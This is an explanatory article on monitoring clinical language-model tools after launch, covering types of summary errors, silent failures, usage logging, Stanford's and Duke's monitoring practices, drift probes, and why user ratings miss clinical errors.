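# Monitoring language models in clinical use for errors that ratings and sampled review miss

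## Clinical language tools and the errors that nobody notices

A clinical language tool is software that uses a large language model to read or write text during patient care. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can summarise a document, answer a question or draft a letter, but it still works by prediction. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, the model produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts, which is why a fluent and confident answer can be wrong. A model's wrong sentences usually read just like its right ones, whereas a tired junior doctor who guesses often leaves a gap or a question mark in the note.

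Most of these tools work on the electronic health record, the digital version of the paper chart. It holds a patient's diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and clinicians' notes. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, says that one record can combine information from many providers over many years. For someone with a long illness, that can be far more than a doctor has time to read before an appointment.

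The chart summary addresses that problem directly. The model receives some or all of the record and writes a short account of it. Another common use is the AI scribe, which writes the note of a visit. Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, describes using one in a family practice in New Jersey. If the patient agrees, Gordon records the conversation on a phone. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording and tells the voices apart, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note in the usual format for that kind of visit. The doctor should review the draft before it enters the record. Other tools draft replies to the messages that patients send through a clinic's website, or suggest diagnoses and treatments.

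The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of 1,342 US physicians reported using AI for chart summaries and 28% for visit notes, charts or billing codes. Another use, drafting replies to patients, was reported by 19%, and 17% reported using AI to help with diagnosis, though some of that last group may be using software that reads images. AI scribes have spread especially fast. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals using record software from Epic, a leading supplier, had adopted them by June 2025. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that one scribe company, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year. If one in a thousand of the resulting notes contained a serious error, there would be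 100,000 wrong notes a year.

### One record and a summary of it

Take an invented patient, Mrs Ellis, aged 74, whose record contains these entries:

- Allergy: penicillin (throat swelling, 2011).
- 3 March: new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Starts apixaban, a drug that slows clotting.
- 19 March: comes to hospital with bleeding from the stomach. Doctors stop apixaban.
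- 22 March: haemoglobin 8.9 g/dL (low). Goes home. Repeat blood count due in one week.

A language model turns the record into this summary:

> Mrs Ellis is a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. In March she came to hospital with bleeding from the stomach, and she started apixaban afterwards. Gastroscopy showed a healing ulcer. Her haemoglobin was 8.9 g/dL when she went home, and she is due a repeat blood count in one week.

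The summary reads well and is mostly right. But the sentence about a gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera, is a *hallucination*, a statement in the output that has no support in the source record. The remark about apixaban is an *inaccuracy*, a statement that contradicts the source record, because Mrs Ellis took the drug first and bled sixteen days later. A doctor who relied on the summary would think that she still takes apixaban and would have no reason to suspect that it contributed to the bleed. The missing penicillin allergy is an *omission*, clinically relevant information that the output should contain but does not.

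Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, define hallucination and inaccuracy in this way and count both, statement by statement, as *unsupported claims*. The summary of Mrs Ellis contains two such claims. Under their working rules, a change in certainty is also an inaccuracy, such as when a probable diagnosis in the chart becomes definite in the summary.

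Omissions are harder to count because there is no sentence to check against the record, so someone must first decide what the summary should have contained. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts missing information as an omission if it was in the reference text and was needed for safe and effective care. A summary that mentioned the allergy but left out the year 2011 would probably pass this test, while one that left out the allergy would fail. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* warns that leaving out safety-critical information can do as much harm as inventing something.

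Researchers use the term "hallucination" loosely. The same review lists omission as a type of hallucination, while *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses the word as an umbrella term for seven categories, including unsafe recommendations. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite different things.

Commercial products make errors of this sort. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three AI scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Two of the products recorded a physical examination for telephone consultations, where none was possible. In one consultation the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, and two products recorded it as given. Overall, 31% of the notes contained at least one error that held up when checked by *model judges*,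 which are language models that grade or check another model's output. This figure depends heavily on how strict the judges are. In a sample of the notes, the share with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. None of these notes came from live care, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient body Healthwatch found scribes making those errors in live care in England.

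A *failure mode* is a recurring kind of error with a shared form or cause. Examples include reversing the order of two events, as in the summary of Mrs Ellis, and writing up the patient's history as a physical examination.

### How an error comes to light

Suppose that a doctor opens Mrs Ellis's summary a week after she goes home. The hospital will learn that its tool reverses events only if the doctor notices the error and reports it, and someone else recognises that this and similar reports describe the same fault. A *silent failure* is a clinically relevant error in a tool's output that triggers no technical fault, complaint or report when it happens. Here, the summary arrived within seconds, and the doctor may well have found it helpful. Engineers outside medicine have the same problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven failure modes in deployed AI agents in which no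 standard metric detected more than two.

Noticing an error is the hardest step, because the doctor has to compare the summary with the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little scrutiny, adds to the difficulty. HealthDay (2026) reports that safety researchers worry that busy clinicians will miss errors and that later doctors will rely on them. Such errors also make the tool harder to monitor. Once a clinician signs a note containing a wrong sentence, that sentence is part of the record. The next summary may repeat it, and a check against the record will then find support for it.

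A clinician who notices an error will often just fix the text and move on. HealthDay reports that Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, and his colleagues end up correcting the notes that an Abridge scribe writes. The correction protects the patient, but nobody else learns of it unless someone tracks the edits, which Abridge says it does.

No one has measured well how often people notice errors in clinical language tools but don't report them, though there are figures for patient harm in general. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals about harm events that its own reviewers had found among their patients, and the hospitals had failed to capture about half of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* attributes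 46% of the missed events to staff not considering what had happened to be harm, and 18% to the hospital not making a practice of recording it. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. These events had injured patients, and a wrong sentence that has not yet hurt anyone seems even less likely to be reported.

Once errors are reported, someone still has to see the pattern. If a tool reversed the order of events in 600 summaries a year, and clinicians noticed one case in five and reported one in ten of those, the hospital would receive twelve reports a year, about one a month, from different departments and in different words. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, and each use leads to a few complaints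 about missing information, too few to mean much on their own. Someone has to pool the complaints before it becomes clear that the model drops material whenever the input exceeds a certain length.

### Right facts, wrong conclusion

The errors so far have been factual, and someone with the record and enough time could find each of them. An answer can also contain errors of reasoning even when every fact it cites matches the record. Suppose that on 29 March Mrs Ellis reports feeling breathless and light-headed on the stairs, and her doctor asks a language tool for the likely cause. The answer correctly mentions the atrial fibrillation, the bleed, the end of apixaban treatment and the haemoglobin of 8.9. It then attributes the symptoms to the irregular heartbeat and recommends a drug to slow the heart.

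Every fact in the answer is correct, but the advice does not fit the patient. She bled from the stomach ten days ago and went home with a low blood count, so she may be bleeding again and urgently needs a blood test. A drug that slows the heart could hide the fast pulse that would otherwise be a warning sign. Checking each cited fact against her record would turn up nothing unsupported. A reader needs some medical knowledge, and has to think about this particular woman, to see the error.

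Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, separate accuracy from safety for the related reason that a factually accurate response can still lead to harm. They also point out that multiple-choice examinations, long the standard test of medical models, often mask failures of reasoning. A model that picks the right option for a bad reason gets the same score. Errors of fact and errors of reasoning are not always easy to separate, though. Shah and colleagues found that some errors in summaries were misread plans of care, such as an investigation of the lungs mistaken for one of the heart. That is a false statement about the record, but it probably comes from a bad inference.

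### Why methods for risk scores transfer poorly

Hospitals had monitored AI before language models arrived, mostly software that scores a patient's risk. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems, according to the federal office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025). The office defines predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that classify individuals or give them a risk score.

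A typical example is a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software gives each patient on a ward a number, and some days later the monitoring team can look up which patients were diagnosed with sepsis. That diagnosis is the *reference standard*, the judgement or later fact against which an output is scored as right or wrong. If the score flagged 70 of every 100 patients with sepsis in the spring and 55 in the autumn, the team can tell that something has changed without reading any outputs.

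Very little of this carries over to a paragraph. Two good doctors would summarise Mrs Ellis's record in different words and with different emphasis, so a departure from a reference summary is not in itself an error. A summary can also match the reference closely and still be wrong, since swapping the order of two events changes hardly any of the words. Often there is no later label either, because nothing added to Mrs Ellis's record in April will show whether the summary of March was wrong. If she does badly, there will be many possible causes, and she may do well even if the summary was wrong.

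Kellogg and colleagues also point out that monitoring teams should expect different problems from a sepsis model and a general language model. A sepsis model is trained for one task on data from particular hospitals and a particular period. Its performance will decline as patients and practices change from those in the data, so the team watches for that drift. A general language model was not trained for a single clinical task on a defined population, so it has no such baseline. Its performance varies with the wording of the prompt, changes in medical knowledge and the setting, and may differ between groups of patients in ways that are hard to predict.

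Risk scores are also hard to monitor. Their labels can be late or missing too, especially when the outcome is years away, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes. If a score correctly warns of sepsis and early antibiotics prevent it, the warning can look like a false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) deliberately excludes language models because monitoring is still an unsolved problem even for predictive systems. But monitoring for predictive systems can at least build on existing research. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the wider field, the academic papers deal mainly with data quality, drift and predictive performance, while most of the material on the quality of generated text comes from outside the academic literature.

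### What testing before launch cannot cover

Some clinical tools run the same instruction on the same kinds of data every time, for instance to find patients who could move to a less intensive ward. Before anyone relies on such a tool, a team can collect past cases, ask clinicians for the right answers and test the tool on those cases.

An open chat tool, where a clinician can type any question about a patient, has no fixed list of cases to test. Shah and colleagues sorted the queries from less than three months' use of ChatEHR, Stanford's chat tool inside the health record, and found 849 clusters of medical tasks. Only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM, a published set of tests that covers 121 kinds of medical work. They conclude that no benchmark or set of benchmarks can anticipate every later use. Clinicians can also phrase the tasks that testers did foresee in countless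 ways. According to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, the US Food and Drug Administration holds that small changes in wording can alter a model's answer and that nobody can test every possible prompt before launch.

The questions also change after launch. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues observe that real questions often differ greatly from those in test sets, and that people adapt their prompts and expectations as they get used to a model. A doctor who first asked for summaries may be asking which drug to stop six months later.

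## Choosing what to record and track after launch

Nobody can test a chat tool on every question in advance, so a hospital has to learn much of the tool's behaviour from real use, and it needs a record of each use to do so. Suppose that in May someone notices that the March summary put Mrs Ellis's apixaban after her bleed. The cause can't be determined from the summary alone. The model may have received both dates and confused them, or the software may never have passed it the entry of 3 March. The hospital would need to change the prompt or model in the first case, and repair the software that fetches the chart in the second.

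### What a log entry must hold

Health record systems already log who opened which chart and when, but those logs do not cover the use of AI models. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a common format called MedLog, in which every call to a model creates one record with nine fields. They took the idea from syslog, the protocol that computer systems use to record events. To reconstruct an error like the one in Mrs Ellis's summary, a team needs at least six things from such a record:

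- The prompt, meaning both the doctor's request and any standing instructions that the hospital adds to it.
- The patient's record as the model saw it at that moment.
- The versions of the model and of the standing instructions.
- The output, word for word, before anyone edited it.
- The user's role, since a nurse and a surgeon may want the same summary for different purposes.
- What the user did next, such as opening the source note, correcting a sentence or copying the text into a letter.

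The record as the model saw it is probably the hardest of these to keep. In ChatEHR, the doctor picks the data sources and a time range before asking anything. A doctor who picked the past year might leave out an allergy entered in 2011, and the omission would then come from the doctor's selection rather than the model. Shah and colleagues also explain that when a record is too long for the model to read at once, ChatEHR splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. The start of apixaban and the bleed could end up in different chunks. MedLog lets a hospital store pointers to chart data instead of copies, which exposes less patient information. But clinicians amend notes and late results arrive, so a pointer is only useful if it leads to the chart as it stood when the model was used.

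Recording the model's version matters because one tool may use several models. In a conference talk, Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford, described a report that estimated hallucination rates separately for three of the models behind ChatEHR. GPT-4o mini, an older model, did much worse than the others, and the team recommended retiring it. If the logs hadn't recorded which model produced each response, the team could only have calculated an average rate, which would have hidden how much worse GPT-4o mini was.

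MedLog has an optional field for the intermediate steps some tools take to reach an answer. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Scout, a chart-search tool that Duke University's health system built. In rare cases, the component that fetches evidence from the chart could fail partway and leave the model to write its answer without any evidence. A log entry with only the question and answer would probably have looked normal. Duke found the fault in testing, and Scout now checks for evidence immediately before the model writes.

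The software opens a MedLog record when a call to the model begins, so even failed calls are recorded. Later messages add the output, the user's feedback and, where possible, what happened to the patient. Full traces take up a lot of storage, so a hospital can keep compact records of every call and detailed traces only for a random sample, after major updates or when something looks risky. The random sample matters most for silent failures, because risk triggers detect only dangers that someone anticipated.

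Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places, and in one of them the logs showed a fault that users could not see. In an intensive care unit in Bern, software called BEACON predicts circulatory or respiratory failure. Doctors there noticed that it raised many alarms just after admission, but not that its risk estimates fell as the latest laboratory result grew older. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average estimate fell from 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The reassuringly low score partly reflected the lack of a recent blood test. BEACON is a risk score, not a language model, but a language model's summary built on stale results could mislead in the same way.

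### Stanford's three layers

Stanford has published unusually detailed accounts of how it tracks ChatEHR, which can use a patient's whole record, up to 20 million tokens (short pieces of text). In September 2025 Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Chat makes up about 40% of usage. The rest comes through programming interfaces, which serve seven *automations*, tools with a fixed prompt for tasks such as looking for infections after surgery. A single router gives access to the various models and handles the logging, according to Kotecha, Stanford's head of data science, in *Nikesh Kotecha on Blueprint for Trust*.

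*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. Each monitoring plan must also specify when someone reviews a measure, who acts if it changes, and what that person does.

System integrity is about whether the software runs. For automations, the team logs response times, the amount of text processed, error codes and the number of patient records handled. For chat, it tracks response times, time-outs, daily users and the types of data that users load. Most chat answers arrive in under 20 seconds. The team also checks for problems that arise before the data reach the model, by periodically fetching the records of some test patients again and comparing them with the stored originals. If a department moved its allergy list to a new form that the software could not read, the model would keep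 writing fluent summaries that left out allergies, and no error code would appear. But the newly fetched record would differ from the stored one.

Performance is about whether the output is right. For some automations, clinicians mark whether they agree with the tool as part of their normal work. They agreed with 81% of its suggestions for hospice care and 77.9% of its suggestions that a hospital physician should help look after a surgical patient. The screen for surgical infections deliberately flags many patients, so the team expects reviewers to confirm only about 10% of them. These figures cover only the patients the tool flagged, not those it missed. Some automations have no performance figure because they went live before the team consistently captured feedback. For chat, the team tracks the most common tasks, the errors that users report and the number of unsupported claims in a sample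 of summaries.

Impact metrics track whether anyone benefits. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as candidates for hospice care, 20% were then referred. The team also measures how often clinicians open and copy the outputs, how much time they save and what the models cost. Chat costs an average of $0.16 a query.

Mrs Ellis's summary would score well on most of these measures, and the impact figures would improve if her doctor copied it into a letter. The mistake could show up only in the performance layer, and only if the doctor noticed and reported it or the summary was in the sample. Keyes says performance was also the hardest layer for Stanford to handle.

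### Fixed tasks and open chat

An automation's performance is much easier to track, because the question stays the same and a team can reuse the cases it labelled for testing before launch. The Stanford team reruns each automation's test set whenever a vendor updates or withdraws a model, and uses the results to decide whether to switch.

A set of a hundred cases, the size that Keyes uses as an example, gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If the model gets 90 of them right, its true accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be between 83% and 94%, and a fall of two or three points after an update would be hard to tell from chance. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the set. Stanford enlarges its sets by adding cases on which clinicians gave feedback during normal work. This saves a lot of labelling, but if a clinician wrongly agreed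 with the tool, the set will contain a wrong answer, and a later model that gets the case right will be marked wrong.

For open chat, the team first has to sort the logs into tasks. At Stanford, a language model rewrites each query as a short standard phrase, such as "Generate discharge summaries". Another program turns each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and an algorithm uses these lists to sort the phrases into 1,000 groups. Merging very similar groups left the 849 clusters. Summaries accounted for 30.3% of queries and record lookups for 27.6%.

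Two clinicians then checked 100 random queries and on average agreed with 73.5% of the labels. The team also labelled queries by language task, such as summarising or answering a question, and two other clinicians agreed with 69.5% of those labels.

When queries carry the wrong task label, error rates for different tasks look more alike than they are. Suppose that a tool gets 20% of summaries and 4% of medication questions wrong, that clinicians ask for equal numbers of both, and that a quarter of each kind carries the other's label. The queries labelled as summaries will have an error rate of 16% (three-quarters of 20% plus a quarter of 4%), and those labelled as medication questions will have one of 8%, so a fivefold difference will appear to be twofold. Wrong labels probably affect Stanford's thumbs-up rates for each task in the same way.

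Labelling errors distort the results for rare tasks more. If 7,000 queries ask for summaries and 50 ask about drug interactions, mislabelling just 1% of the summaries as interaction questions adds 70 stray queries to the smaller group, so its error rate will mostly reflect summaries. A clinician should therefore check the labels in a group before anyone acts on its error rate. Duke avoids part of this problem because Scout's users can save prompts for reuse, and the log records which saved prompt was run. Those uses need no sorting, but they made up only 19% of Scout's tasks.

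### Adding up weak signals

Breaking errors down by task also leaves few errors to count for each task. Kellogg and colleagues propose *capability-based monitoring*, which groups tasks by the underlying skill, such as summarising, extracting data or translating. If three tools use the same model to summarise, a weakness in summarising may affect all three, so the hospital should count their errors together.

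Take their hypothetical hospital again, and suppose that it normally receives four reports a month of missing information about each of its three tools, for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. One month it receives seven about each. If reports arrive independently, chance alone will produce seven or more about a given tool in about one month out of nine, so none of the three departments has much reason to investigate. Together, though, the tools have drawn 21 reports where 12 would be normal. Chance would produce a total that high about once in seven years. (These odds come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.)

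Pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose that reports about discharge summaries jump from four to ten while the other two tools stay at four. For one tool, chance would produce ten or more reports about once in ten years. But the pooled total is only 18, and chance would produce a total at least that high about once in 16 months, so someone watching only the total might well ignore it. The total could even stay at 12 if one tool got worse while another improved. A team therefore has to watch the separate counts as well as the total, and accept more false alarms. The departments also need to use the same error categories so that their counts can be added together.

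Kellogg and colleagues offer no results from a real hospital, and they accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. But an incident at Duke fits their argument. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. Duke corrected the prompt, then added the correction to the standing instructions used for every Scout answer, so it also covers other tasks involving doses.

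### Probing for unannounced changes

When several tools share a vendor's model, they can all change on the same day. The hospital may not know about the change, in which case nobody reruns the test sets. One remedy is to send the model the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with a stored baseline.

Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, took an unusual measurement of ChatGPT 5.4. In each of 190 trials, the model had to say which of two items would be harder if both were solid blocks of the same size. The items were ten materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five abstract concepts (life, kindness, silence, justice and death). Harada then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which scores the items so that the gap between two scores determines how likely one is to be judged harder than the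 other. With marshmallow fixed at 0 and steel at 100, kindness scored 14 and death 87. The scores have no medical meaning, but they can be used to detect changes in the model. For example, if death scored 60 next month under the same prompt, the model would probably have changed.

A probe is useful only if its answers stay the same as long as the model does not change. Harada repeated 64 pairs, and each produced the same winner every time. A more substantial change to the prompt reversed 3 of 36 pairs, so a team also has to keep the prompt fixed. Answers to clinical questions tend to be less stable. In another of the MedLog trials, a language model in San Diego answered questions for a sepsis quality report several times per patient. Its answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was about identifying an infection. If a team has 100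 probes and each answer differs from the baseline 5% of the time by chance, the team should expect about five changed answers per run. Twelve or more would be a good reason to investigate, since chance would produce that many in fewer than one run in 200.

Harada ran the main test in a single session, so we don't yet know whether the method would catch a real update. A changed fingerprint also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, and an update could make clinical summaries worse without making the term "kindness" any harder. Harada suggests adding more clinical terms, such as self-harm and consent. A hospital could also write records for invented patients like Mrs Ellis, with a known order of events, and have the model summarise them every week.

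### What adoption figures leave out

Figures on use are the easiest to get from a log. In the 11 months to August 2026, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks. New users rose from 2.9 to 61 a day when Duke opened Scout to clinicians across the health system in July. Six months after their first month of use, 46% of the users the team could follow that long were active. Senior doctors asked for a summary in half their tasks, while nurses more often asked Scout to assess or work something out. Breaking down tasks by role helps a monitoring team decide which tasks to check first and whom to train.

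Yeh and colleagues did not set out to measure correctness, and their usage figures are a poor substitute for it, since a doctor may return to a tool simply because it is fast. The cost figures are even easier to misread. The median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August, partly because Duke replaced the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window, although users could still enter earlier dates by hand. This drop would look like an improvement on a dashboard even if the shorter window led the tool to miss more information, such as an allergy recorded only in 2011. The adoption figures would not show a rise in such omissions.

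In a separate trial of Scout's accuracy, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinical staff ten cases each, five to complete with Scout and five with the health record alone. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which cases had been completed with Scout. Scout cut the time taken by 37.6%, and any loss of accuracy was no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin the team had set in advance. Participants were told to verify their work, so the scores reflect the combined accuracy of a person and Scout. Reviewers also manually checked 187 of Scout's own claims and found none fabricated, which is reassuring but compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%.

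Duke asks for more evidence as a saved prompt reaches more people. A prompt shared by up to about five people must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed in more than 85% of them. With five cases, it must succeed in all of them, and a prompt that fails one time in four would still pass 24% of the time. Duke requires continuing automated checks only for prompts approved for the whole health system, and just two of the 752 saved prompts had reached that stage. For prompts that only one person uses, Duke relies on that person to check every output. But the dose errors in the discharge summaries looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot them.

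## What user ratings show and what they miss

Usage figures don't show whether an answer was right, so hospitals and vendors also ask users to rate the answers. ChatEHR puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each response, and a user who picks thumbs-down can type what was wrong. Abridge collects star ratings and written comments, according to HealthDay.

### What each kind of feedback measures

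A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's verdict on one answer, but the icon doesn't indicate what to judge. Mrs Ellis's doctor might well give the March summary a thumbs-up because it was quick and mentioned the bleed. Star ratings show how much someone approved, but not why. Users can explain what went wrong in a written comment, though this takes them the most effort.

A satisfaction survey asks about the tool as a whole, usually after some weeks of use. Many surveys ask how likely people are to recommend the tool, from 0 to 10. The *net promoter score* is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* describes a pilot in which this score fell from +20.0 to +11.8, while the median answer rose from 7.5 to 8. Only 17 people completed the second survey, so each could move the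 score by about six points. The response rate had also dropped from 71.4% to 48.6%, and the views of those who didn't respond are unknown.

People often recommend a tool, or don't, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, some physicians surveyed about AI-drafted replies to patients disliked the "overly nice" tone, and one said the empathy made sending the message feel better. Approval can also rise while use falls. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding*, a team changed the prompt behind such drafts for 27 clinicians. The odds of negative feedback fell by more than half, but the clinicians used fewer of the drafts.

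A rating can be only as informative as the question raters were asked. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) showed the same chatbot answers to five physicians and ten lay people. The physicians rated medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated ease of understanding and trustworthiness. A high trustworthiness score from someone who can't judge the medical content is not evidence that the content is accurate.

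### Who rates, and what they reject

Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied seven months of feedback on Stanford's chat tool. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Shah and colleagues had earlier reported that roughly 5% of users give feedback, but that figure includes anyone who rated even one answer. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and deliberate tests, Unell and colleagues had 878 ratings to analyse, a third of them negative.

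The users who rate the tool are a skewed sample of all its users. Residents, doctors in specialist training, used it often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it often. In the first three months, about three times as many physicians as residents had tried ChatEHR (424 and 151). But physicians gave about sixteen times as many of the 878 ratings as residents did (346 and 21). If residents use the tool for different work, such as reviewing an unfamiliar patient's chart at night, the hospital will get little feedback about errors in those answers.

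The counts in the two Stanford papers suggest that users left a usable rating on about 1.9% of interactions up to late November but only about 0.8% afterward. Between the two periods, the share of ratings that were negative rose from under 30% to 39%. The tool may have got worse, or perhaps only annoyed users kept rating it.

Unell and colleagues then tried to predict a thumbs-down before the language model had written anything. They trained a simple statistical model on the query's text, the user's profession and department, and which language model would answer. The statistical model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.719, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.670 to 0.767. This means it would give a randomly chosen rejected query a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect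 ranking would give 1.

The model still scored 0.715 without the text of the query, compared with 0.618 when it used the text alone. Information about who was asking and which language model would answer therefore helped more than the question itself. More data might change this, since a few hundred ratings are not many for learning from text. But the result suggests that a thumbs-down depends a good deal on the person giving it.

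The clearest case is cardiology, where physicians rejected 9 of 10 rated answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another of a one-line summary that left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the reason for admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians demand more detail, while a broad summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner's work. The nurse practitioners may also have received similar errors without noticing them. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, and the ten from physicians may have come from only two or three people.

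Unell and colleagues argue that acceptance is worth measuring in its own right, and they don't offer rejection as a measure of error. A correct answer doesn't help patients if nobody finds it useful, and clinicians abandon tools that don't fit their work. Benchmarks measure average correctness on prepared questions, which is a poor guide to whether a particular nurse can use a particular answer. Ratings are sparse, but they come from real use and cost almost nothing to collect. Predicting acceptance in advance would also let the software decline to answer or add a check.

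The predictions are not yet good enough to do much of this. At a strict setting, the model flagged 25 of 427 later queries. Users had rejected 22 of those, but the model missed another 146 rejections. At the most cautious setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 queries, which is almost the same as checking them all.

Measuring acceptance helps a hospital judge whether the tool is useful, but it misses silent failures, which by definition draw no complaint. If a doctor gave a thumbs-up to a summary with an error they hadn't noticed, a model trained on ratings would learn to treat similar summaries as low-risk.

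### A 72.6% approval rate beside 2.33 unsupported claims

Users gave a thumbs-up to 72.6% of the rated ChatEHR answers that summarised a patient's history. In the same months, Shah and colleagues used a second language model to compare summaries with charts, and estimated that the average summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). These figures come from different samples, so they don't show that clinicians approve of summaries with two errors in them. The approval rate covers only answers that someone chose to rate, while the error count comes from 719 summaries in a 10% sample of all conversations. If users rated those summaries at the overall rate of 1.6%, only about a dozen had any rating.

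The summaries that clinicians rated may have been better than the rest, or may have covered simpler patients. Summaries also varied a lot around the average, and half of those sampled had at most one unsupported claim. Some unsupported claims, such as naming the wrong author of a note, may be harmless.

If the rated summaries were like the rest, half of them would have had two or more unsupported claims. The other half could account for at most 50 percentage points of the 72.6% that received a thumbs-up, so at least 22.6% of the rated summaries would have received a thumbs-up despite having two or more unsupported claims. Stanford could test whether the rated summaries were like the rest by running the same check on every summary that users rated.

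### Reviews of medical chatbots

In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) studied medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They found 6,233, of which 90.8% had no user ratings. For the 1,000 with the most conversations, they compared reviews with four scores meant to reveal hallucination. They asked each chatbot a diagnostic question five times. A model judge marked the answers for accuracy and completeness, and three formulas measured how closely the text matched the case and how uncertain the chatbot was.

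The correlations between reviews and scores ranged from −0.045 to 0.073, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely recognise clinical errors.

Noisy scores could produce the same result. Random error in a measurement multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measurement's *reliability*, the share of its variation that reflects real differences. Human reviewers agreed with the automated scoring in at least 90.5% of cases, so the marking was probably not very noisy. But five answers to one question are weak evidence of how a chatbot handles other questions. Suppose a 100-question exam would measure the chatbots' accuracy with a reliability of 0.9, which is good for an exam. By the standard formula for test length, a single question would have a reliability of only about 0.08. A true correlation of 0.2 would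 then appear as 0.06, and a true correlation of 0.5 as 0.14. With 1,000 chatbots, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.06 in either direction. Noise could therefore hide a weak link between reviews and accuracy, but probably not a strong one.

The review figures are a bigger problem than the scores. Positive reviews correlated with the number of conversations at 0.9999 and negative reviews at 0.9656, as raw counts would. A chatbot with ten times as many users gets about ten times as many reviews of both kinds, however accurate it is. Comparing accuracy with the share of reviews that are negative would be a better test, but even that might show little, since 94% of the rated chatbots averaged four stars or more. The study gives good reason not to choose a medical chatbot by its popularity, but it doesn't show how often users notice errors, and most of these users were probably not clinicians.

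### When complaints fall

Even if the level of ratings is a poor guide to accuracy, a change in them might be more informative. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tracked feedback on Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to visits and turns them into structured chart entries. Clinicians sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%.

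Shah, Hines and colleagues interpret this as improvement, and they have some evidence for it. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient, his daughter. The team traced such errors to a vague instruction about who was speaking, rewrote it and switched to better speech recognition. Such reports then dropped to two. The team also tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, and the median score rose from 84% to about 94%. But nearly all of that gain came with newer vendor models, and the earlier prompt changes had barely moved the median.

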